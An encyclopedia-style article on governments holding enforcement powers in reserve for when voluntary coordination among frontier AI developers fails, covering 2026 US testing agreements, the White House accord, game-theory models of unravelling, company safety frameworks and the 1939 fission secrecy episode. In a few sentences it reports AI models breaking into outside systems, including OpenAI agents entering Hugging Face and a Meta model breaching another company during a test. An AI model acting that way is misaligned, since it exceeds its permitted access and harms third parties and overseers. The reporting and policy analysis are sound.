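# Fallback Enforcement for Voluntary AI Coordination

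## Voluntary deferral, refusal and fallback

Fallback enforcement, in AI governance, is legal power that a government prepares in advance and uses only if voluntary cooperation among AI developers fails. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Legislators often define these models by the computing power used to train them. The companies' voluntary cooperation is recent. Several now let government testers examine a model before its public release. In 2026 OpenAI also narrowed a release at officials' request and paused some of its own training, although no federal licensing law required it to do either.

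A company that voluntarily holds back a model for a month gives its rivals a month to gain ground, and it will accept that more readily if it expects them to hold back too. One refusal can therefore weaken every other company's reason to continue. Supporters of a fallback hope that developers will keep their commitments if they know a government can act against any that don't. Critics doubt this, and some think that preparing such a power would undermine the voluntary agreement.

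### Four terms

*Voluntary deferral* is a developer's choice to delay, limit or submit for review something it could lawfully train or release now. OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an early and unusually strong promise to defer. OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. The deferral would have been voluntary because no law would have required OpenAI to stop competing.

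A developer defers only if it was free to proceed, so obeying a licence condition is not deferral. Suppose Congress forbade the release of any frontier model without a licence, and every licence required thirty days of government testing. A developer that waited the thirty days would be complying with the law. If no law required the wait and the developer waited because officials had asked, it would be deferring. An outside observer could not tell the two cases apart from the behaviour alone. Similarly, a company that postpones a training run because it has run out of chips is not deferring, however it describes the delay.

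An *informal regime* is a set of shared expectations among developers and governments that no court or agency can enforce. One example is the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. It has no legal force, and President Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Product-liability law also pushes developers to test what they sell, but it is outside the informal regime because a court can enforce it even against a company that signed no agreement. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force that Trump set up after the accord, has named product-liability law as part of the framework for holding developers accountable, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

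A *non-cooperating developer* is one that is able to do what the others are deferring but does not join the agreement, leaves it, or joins and does not comply. Suppose five companies give government testers a month with any model that can find and exploit software flaws, while a sixth puts an equally capable model on general sale the day it is ready. The sixth is a non-cooperating developer, even though it has broken no law. A company that lacks the ability does not meet the definition, even if it stays out of the agreement. The chip designer AMD and the data-software company Palantir both sent executives to the White House meeting in September and did not sign the accord, but neither is known for training frontier models, so neither had much to defer.

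A *fallback* is an enforcement power prepared in advance and used only if voluntary cooperation fails. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. This power would be a fallback if the government held it in reserve. In May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering compulsory review of every frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Such review would not be a fallback, because it would bind all developers from the first day, willing or not, and so replace voluntary cooperation.

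### What American developers have agreed to

The oldest current arrangement is a set of testing agreements between AI developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards institute. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, were announced in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still-unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that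 testers can see what the models can do unrestrained.

According to NIST, CAISI gets access and information, and the developer makes "voluntary product improvements". NIST mentions no power to hold up a release, so a developer whose model did badly could fix it or release it anyway. CAISI's own position is also weak. Tom's Hardware reported in May that it had no permanent legal standing and that no bill to change this had passed. The administration pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days, and the successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Transformer reported in July.

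Trump then gave pre-release testing a second basis by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, after a signing planned for May fell through. He directed officials to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials were also to work with developers to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners". Those partners get the model before everyone else, so a developer that used the whole period could keep the general public waiting well over a month.

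Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The order does not forbid licensing under other laws, although a White House official later described it as barring any such requirement, in a statement reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal authority untouched. The Commerce Department used one such authority in the same month, when it barred foreigners from access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

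OpenAI was the first company to go through voluntary review. On 26 June it opened its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, and told the government which partners were taking part. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was doing this at the government's request and did not want the process to become "the long-term default". *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of vetted partners at about 20. During the preview, CAISI ran further tests and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The company set general release for 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

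OpenAI's deferral was voluntary by the definition above, since the company could lawfully have released the models in June. The White House agreed. After Axios reported a government "green light", an official told it that "No such permission is required or granted". Others were less sure. *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* (Washenko, 2026) ran under the line "So much for voluntary review". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. A request carries more pressure when it comes from a government that has driven a competitor's models off the market in the same month. It is probably fairest to say that OpenAI made a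 lawful choice under pressure, partly from powers that nobody had designed for the purpose.

The framework that Trump had ordered in June was ready by its August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that it covers tests of a model's hacking ability and that it too is voluntary. The administration chose not to publish the framework, so much else about it is secondhand. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together an outline from people familiar with the process and from other reports. The framework reportedly applies to closed-source models that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk, although one person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had defined neither condition. Developers may submit a nearly finished model for up to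 30 days, during which it sits in a high-security environment and their own employees may have only limited access to it. If so, a company that submits a model also gives up some of its own use of it during that time.

Both supporters and sceptics of regulation criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank generally wary of regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The secrecy also complicates fallback enforcement, because a government that wants to penalise a developer for departing from the framework would first have to make the framework public.

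On 29 September came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and six companies signed: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general.) Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed it and circulated the draft, according to reports that Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, brought together. Each signatory accepts four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out in some detail:

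- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from breaking into outside systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they uncover.

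The accord names no common auditor or testing method. It contains no penalties and originally had no dates. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, which might later become law.

The deadlines came on 3 December, after the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration task force on which Kupor serves. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House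 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

These arrangements mostly concern the release of finished models, including who gets them, when, and after which tests. Deferring development is more expensive. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace the development of new models. Altman and Musk backed the call, and Trump dismissed the concerns behind it as the work of "negative forces", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The call did not itself defer any development, but OpenAI paused some of its own work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, it then stopped training and evaluating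 its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

A promise to delay a model's release is much easier to check than a promise to pause training. If a company says it will not release a model until July, the public can see in June whether it has kept its word. A pause in training happens inside data centres, so outsiders have only the developer's own account unless it lets somebody in.

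### Five kinds of refusal

A developer can refuse to take part in an informal regime in at least five ways: never joining, leaving, joining without complying, entering late, or operating beyond the regime's reach, either from abroad or by publishing its models' weights. Some of these are much easier for outsiders to detect than others, which matters for any fallback because a government will struggle to justify using an enforcement power against a refusal it cannot show took place.

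Comparing the list of signatories with the list of companies that could have signed reveals less than it appears to, even though never joining seems the easiest to spot. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed the September accord, for example, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were both at the lunch where the other executives agreed the text.

Microsoft did not sign the accord, but it cooperates on testing in other ways. It is one of the five developers with a CAISI agreement, under which it submits frontier models for testing, and it announced a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. In November it also signed the Paris Call, an international declaration that promises outside testing. The accord does not require signatories to hold back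 any model, so a company that stays out gains no head start over those that sign, though it saves the cost of an auditor and perhaps some embarrassment. Microsoft may have had an innocent reason for not signing, since the accord went from an idea to a ceremony in about a week, but its actual reason is unknown.

The evidence that Amazon is cooperating is weaker, since it is not among the five developers with CAISI agreements. But its absence from two lists is only weak evidence of refusal. To show that Amazon was not cooperating, one would need to know that it had a model of the relevant strength and had trained or released it without the checks its competitors accept. If Amazon refused a specific request from CAISI, that would be much stronger evidence than the lack of a signed agreement.

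Withdrawal from a commitment should also be visible, but a company can let a promise lapse without announcing it. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles that omits the Charter's promise to stand aside for a safer project. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside. That may well be right, but OpenAI did not expressly withdraw the promise, and the Charter was still on its website in June. In the new statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote of expecting periods in which OpenAI would work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is an expectation with no stated condition, whereas the Charter made a commitment and at least sketched the condition for it. Outsiders can compare the two texts, but they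 cannot tell whether OpenAI would honour the Charter's promise, because no one has publicly called on it to do so.

Refusal is hardest to see when a developer joins and then does not comply. Early in 2027 anyone will be able to check whether the six signatories have announced their plans for technical controls, and probably whether they have hired auditors. It will be harder to tell whether the controls work, because the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and the accord does not provide for publication. Several of the commitments are also hard to break. For example, a company that promised only to "aim" for a board meeting by 31 January has kept its promise even if it tried to schedule one and failed. Kupor seems aware of the problem. MeriTalk reported that he said in October that the task force was not "just going to sit around" until companies reported that their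 work was done, and that he suggested officials should keep the ability to verify compliance themselves.

Accidents can reveal non-compliance, but they are ambiguous evidence. In a case Nolan described, Meta disclosed in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test, after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access. This was before the accord. A similar incident at a signatory today would show that the controls had failed on that occasion, but not whether the company had neglected them or had built them in good faith and got them wrong. Only someone with access to the company's records could tell. A fallback that treated every failure as a refusal would punish the companies that report their failures.

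A developer that joins late is in effect refusing until it signs. In June 2026, when OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models for review, the White House publicly pressed Meta to do the same, and Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Tom's Hardware had written in May that every major American frontier developer was taking part, without counting Meta. By August Meta was at the White House meeting on the testing framework, and in September its chief executive was drafting the accord, so the delay looks more like slow negotiation than a strategy. But a developer that was delaying strategically would behave in much the same way at first. It would express goodwill, keep talking, and release its strongest model before its signature took effect. Outsiders can check whether a developer released a major model between the first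 request to join and its own signature. If it did, it benefited from the others' restraint without sharing in it.

The remaining kind of refusal comes from developers that an American regime cannot easily reach because they operate from abroad or publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that let anyone copy and run a model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. According to Transformer, the model still lagged the American frontier but was good enough to cause panic in Washington. Anyone can download and test a model released this way, which outsiders cannot do with an unreleased OpenAI model. The earlier stages of development are much harder to observe, including which chips the developer used and where.

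Foreign developers and published weights pose different enforcement problems, though the same companies often present both. An American emergency order, which suspends a particular model's development or release, cannot reach a developer in Beijing, but the developer's own government could still restrain it. An American developer that publishes weights is fully subject to American law, but an order cannot undo the release once the files have spread. The August framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and Nolan found that even companies that work with such models were unsure whether they could submit one. On the reported terms, an American company that published a dangerous open-weight model would not be refusing the framework, because the framework does not cover its model.

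## How one refusal can unravel an agreement

Much voluntary deferral is *conditional cooperation*, in which a developer defers as long as it expects enough of its rivals to do the same. One refusal may then lead a second developer to stop deferring, then a third, and so on, in a process called unravelling. How a fallback could prevent this depends on why cooperation is conditional, for which game theory offers two standard explanations.

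### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two developers must each choose whether to defer a model or go ahead with it. The illustrative numbers below give the value of each outcome to the developer making the choice, and higher is better.

| Developer's choice | Rival defers | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Defer (either game) | 3 | 0 |
| Go ahead (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
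| Go ahead (assurance game) | 2 | 1 |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each developer does better by refusing to defer, whatever its rival does. A developer that goes ahead gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival defers, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also goes ahead. Both therefore go ahead and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had deferred. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will defer still does better by going ahead.

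In an *assurance game*, a developer does best to defer if the others defer. Going ahead alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the developer fears an accident with its own model. But a developer that expects its rival to go ahead should go ahead too. If a developer thinks the rival will defer with probability r, deferring is worth 3r on average and going ahead is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. Deferring is at least as good when r is at least one half.

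In the prisoner's dilemma, a fallback has to remove the gain from refusing. With these numbers, a refuser's expected penalty must be greater than 1. If a refuser sees a one-in-five chance of a penalty worth 4, the expected penalty is 0.8, which is too small. If the chance is one in two, the expected penalty is 2, and deferring becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The assurance game requires much less of a fallback, which need only make each developer at least 50% confident that the other will defer. It might do so without punishing anyone, for instance by giving inspectors the power to confirm that a rival has stopped.

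Commentators usually describe AI developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, as in the Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies tend to describe something closer to an assurance game. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, complained that the company had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. They argued that common standards would remove the disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

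These statements are weak evidence, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to make them. It gains if its rivals believe it and defer. The Anthropic essay also follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma when it warns that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous", since whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead.

The answer probably depends on the developer and what it is deferring, and it may also depend on how dangerous the developers think their models are. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), perpetual racing could be sustained when the risk was low but not when it was high.

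### A cascade among nine members

With more than two developers, whether an agreement holds depends on each member's tolerance, meaning the number of refusals it will accept. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a regime has nine members. The first tolerates no rivals that do not defer, the second tolerates one, the third two, and so on up to the ninth, which tolerates eight.

Then one outsider refuses. The member with a tolerance of 0 leaves, so two developers are no longer deferring. That is too many for the member that tolerates one, which leaves and brings the number to three. This continues until the last member, which tolerates eight, faces nine and leaves. All nine members have left, although eight of them would have tolerated a single refusal.

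If the first member's tolerance were 1 instead of 0 and nothing else changed, the outsider would still refuse, but every member could tolerate one refuser, so nobody would leave. The average tolerance would rise only from 4 to about 4.1, so a survey that reported only the average would miss the difference between a stable agreement and one that collapses completely.

A fallback that cannot reassure the most nervous member can still stop the departures partway. If it raises the middle member's tolerance from 4 to 5, the four more nervous members leave and the other five stay. Reassuring only the most nervous member leaves very little margin, because if a second outsider refuses, the two members that tolerate only one refuser leave and the other seven follow.

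In this simple model, even a late intervention can restore the agreement. Suppose a government stops the outsider only after all nine members have left. The most tolerant member now faces eight rivals that are not deferring, which it can accept, so it starts deferring again. The next member then faces only seven, and the members return in reverse order until all nine are deferring. Real developers could not reverse course so completely. By then some would have sold their models to customers or published the weights, and they could not undo either by promising to defer again.

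### When a member keeps deferring

A member's tolerance stands in for a calculation about costs and benefits. In its simplest form, a member keeps deferring while

(1 − p) × L ≤ S

where p is the chance that someone stops the refuser in time, L is the loss to the member if nobody does, and S is the value the member gets from deferring. Strictly, L should include only the loss that the member could avoid by leaving.

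If L = 10 and S = 3, in arbitrary units, the member stays if 1 − p is at most 0.3, so p must be at least 0.7. A government with only an even chance of stopping the refuser in time would lose this member, even if it were certain to win in court eventually.

The condition can be rearranged as p ≥ 1 − S/L, and a government can try to change any of the three quantities. If it halves the loss to 5, perhaps by slowing the refuser down without stopping it, the required chance falls from 0.7 to 0.4. Doubling S, the value of deferring, to 6 has the same effect. Once S is as large as L, the member stays even without a fallback. But if other members have left and the loss has risen to 15, the required chance rises to 0.8, so a fallback that would have kept members in the regime in the first week may be too weak by the fourth.

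Only the member's own estimate of p matters here, so a government that keeps a strong power secret from the developers does not raise that estimate.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition erodes caution. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

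Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin D. To overtake a leader that chooses safety s, the runner-up must choose a level below s − D, and its expected payoff is then just under s − D. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). It holds back as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which works out as s ≤ D/e. The leader can therefore afford a level of safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster, it chooses s = 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. (These values are illustrations too.)

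More teams and more enmity both raise the danger in the model, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find in *Racing to the precipice* that danger also rises the more the teams know about one another's capabilities. This does not necessarily count against Anthropic's wish for verification, because in the model a team learns how close its rivals are, whereas verification would tell it whether they had stopped.

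The model is also static, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in restating it. Each team chooses only once, so none can defer for a while, watch what the others do and then respond. The model therefore cannot produce conditional cooperation or a cascade.

Later models let the race run over time, and some of them reach the opposite conclusion about information. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace. Other results agree with the original model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

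Another line of work adds the possibility of punishment. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that follow safety procedures incur a cost and advance more slowly than teams that ignore them. The more often a team ignores them, the higher its risk of a setback. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover a team is unsafe and abandon its products. Two teams share the market in proportion to their speed, so an unsafe team that is one and a half times as fast as a safe one takes 60% of the market rather than half. A one-in-five chance of exposure lowers its expected share to 48%, which removes the advantage of being unsafe, leaving aside the prize for finishing first. A fallback would have to remove the same kind of advantage in a prisoner's dilemma, but here the risk of losing customers does so without government involvement.

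### What company frameworks say about rivals

The largest developers publish frameworks that set out which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some of these frameworks describe how an agreement could begin to unravel.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers what OpenAI may do if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are.

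Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, since they must stay stronger than the refuser's. But if every developer adopted the same clause, all of them could lower their safeguards to just above the weakest developer's. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as more developers drop their safeguards, because one more weakly protected model then adds less to the risk. OpenAI was still assessing its models against the framework in August 2026, when it announced that it would revise the framework.

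Anthropic goes further in making its commitments depend on rivals. Its original policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The company dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. The introduction to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

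An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic still promises about "highly capable" models, broadly those that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed. The delay can end when Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

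Neither promise covers the case where a single frontier developer refuses. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models, and two of the rivals can show that theirs are safe but the third can't. Anthropic is not alone in the lead, and not all of its competitors are careful, so it has not committed to delay. In cascade terms, its written commitment has a tolerance of 0. Anthropic may tolerate more than that in practice, since it also says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

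The two companies also respond in opposite ways to uncertainty about their rivals. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system before it relaxes any safeguards, so they stay in place while the facts are unclear. Anthropic is committed to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals, and without that evidence it can proceed. A rival that kept its safety work secret could therefore release Anthropic from its commitment without refusing anything.

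Google DeepMind's wording was more general. In its 2025 framework, the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many would have to, or what it would do if they did not. The company has since revised the document, most recently in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, so the 2025 wording is better evidence of its reasoning at the time than of its current commitments.

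The Centre for the Governance of AI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but feared that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, making it harder for laboratories to coordinate later with each other and with governments. If they are right, restraint can unravel even when no company loses customers, because one company's retreat makes the next one easier to defend.

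### Does one refuser destroy the regime?

A single refuser will destroy a voluntary regime only if it is near the frontier, its gain is visible to the members, and the members have no other reasons to defer. The members' tolerances must also be close enough together that each departure triggers the next.

The premise about the frontier is sound, and it means that most refusers can't unravel an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any refuser could unravel an agreement, no voluntary arrangement could have lasted. In the full-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, only the gap between the leader and the runner-up matters, so a reckless team in third place changes nothing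 unless it catches up.

How close a refuser must be to overtake the members of an agreement depends on the length of the deferral. A refuser three months behind cannot overtake anyone during a 30-day government test, but it can during a six-month pause in training. A long pause therefore exposes its members to many more potential refusers than a short test does. How close a refuser seems also matters, as Washington's alarm over Kimi K3 showed.

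The premise about visibility is only partly right. A member cannot react to a gain it knows nothing about, and OpenAI's clause requires proof, but a member can also react to suspicion. Altman and Brockman complained that they did not know what other laboratories were doing, and Anthropic's promises lapse when the evidence runs out. Training is easy to hide, so a regime that covers it could lose members even if nobody had refused. A visible refusal might even do less damage than suspicion, because members could see how far ahead the refuser was and whether anyone was stopping it.

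The premise that members have no other reason to defer fits the events of 2026 worst. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, says the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because early signs suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, reported "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It did not make any of these measures conditional on what its rivals did. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for similar reasons.

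Anthropic, whose policy is the most explicit about rivals, also deferred alone. On 30 November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to a frontier model, which could grow if its safeguards were not ready by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). (InfoCom describes the delay as one to the training of new models.)

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) gives a commercial reason for such restraint. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and adds that customers sometimes have the same effect. This is a chief executive's account of the company's own influence, and Amodei concedes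 that competition also drives a race to the bottom. Still, it suggests that S in the deferral condition is well above zero for some developers.

These cases show that developers will accept some disadvantage without waiting for their rivals, but not how much. OpenAI's two announced pauses together lasted less than a month, and both followed failures to contain its own models. CyberScoop read Amodei's essay as a sign that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe development to falling behind. A developer may well defer for six weeks for its own reasons but give up in the sixth month, when a rival has taken its customers.

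Nobody knows the developers' actual tolerances or, therefore, whether a first departure would lead to a second. On this evidence, though, one refuser is unlikely to end a regime of 30-day tests, which are a small burden and which several developers have their own reasons to accept. A pause of six months or more is much more vulnerable because the potential loss is larger, more rivals are close enough to overtake a developer that pauses, and members have to rely on one another's reports of what is happening inside the data centres. A fallback would therefore be needed mainly for long pauses.

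## Four informal regimes that met a refusal

Nobody has measured how much refusal AI developers would tolerate, but there are records of how members of four earlier regimes responded to a refusal. Physicists tried to keep fission research secret in 1939. Oil producers in East Texas worked under output limits in the early 1930s. Three governments stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. In 2015, leading scientists declared it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies. Only the physicists' attempt collapsed because somebody declined to join.

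### Fission research, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. The important question was how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, because if it releases more than one, those neutrons can split further nuclei and start a chain reaction. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led a rival group in Paris. He warned Joliot about bombs and promised to cable him if the Americans decided to withhold their results.

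No cable came for weeks. Enrico Fermi, who was working on fission at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did but did not mention secrecy (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). The French therefore knew they had a competitor and had no reason to think it would withhold its results. In mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing and had asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers.

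The actual request reached Paris at the end of March, in a telegram from Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf. Under the plan, physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the submission date established who had been first, but the journals would delay printing. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised their support, Niels Bohr agreed to go along, and a Washington group working on fission promised to withhold future papers.

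Joliot refused within a week. According to Weart, the French group disliked secrecy on principle and expected the results to leak anyway. They also feared that a rival would publish first, leaving them struggling to raise money for work on nuclear power. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A news release had also wrongly suggested that the Washington group had beaten them to their discovery.

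In a letter to Szilard on 19 April, Joliot accepted the principle of an agreement but wrote that it would be effective only if it covered every laboratory able to work on the question. His position was conditional cooperation with a tolerance of 0. Joliot had reason to be polite after refusing, so the letter may overstate how willing he was. But Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it, which suggests that they needed reassurance more than punishment.

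Szilard wanted the Americans to keep withholding their papers without the French. He argued that they would know Joliot's results while he would not know theirs, so he would eventually have to join. Fermi was not convinced. George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had to settle the matter, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group released its papers. In a memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard blamed the collapse on Joliot's publication and refusal to cooperate, but the Americans gave up secrecy before testing whether withholding their results would make Joliot join.

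On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research programmes followed in both countries. Weart thinks it may have done the same in the Soviet Union. How much time secrecy would have gained is uncertain, because the discovery of fission was already public and any competent group could have repeated the measurement.

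No law restrained any of these physicists, and the American government did not want to step in. As late as April 1940, an admiral who attended a meeting of its uranium committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Some had already begun to. Szilard held back a paper on how to build a reactor, and Fermi, at Pegram's request, kept secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German physicists got this measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the carbon result might have changed the course of the war.

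In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a step on the route to plutonium without realising its importance for fission, and colleagues protested from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send sensitive papers to a review committee before publication. The committee circulated the papers, told the editors which to withhold, and expected those to appear later with their original dates. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, called the arrangement "purely voluntary" and very successful. It was still nominally in effect in June 1945.

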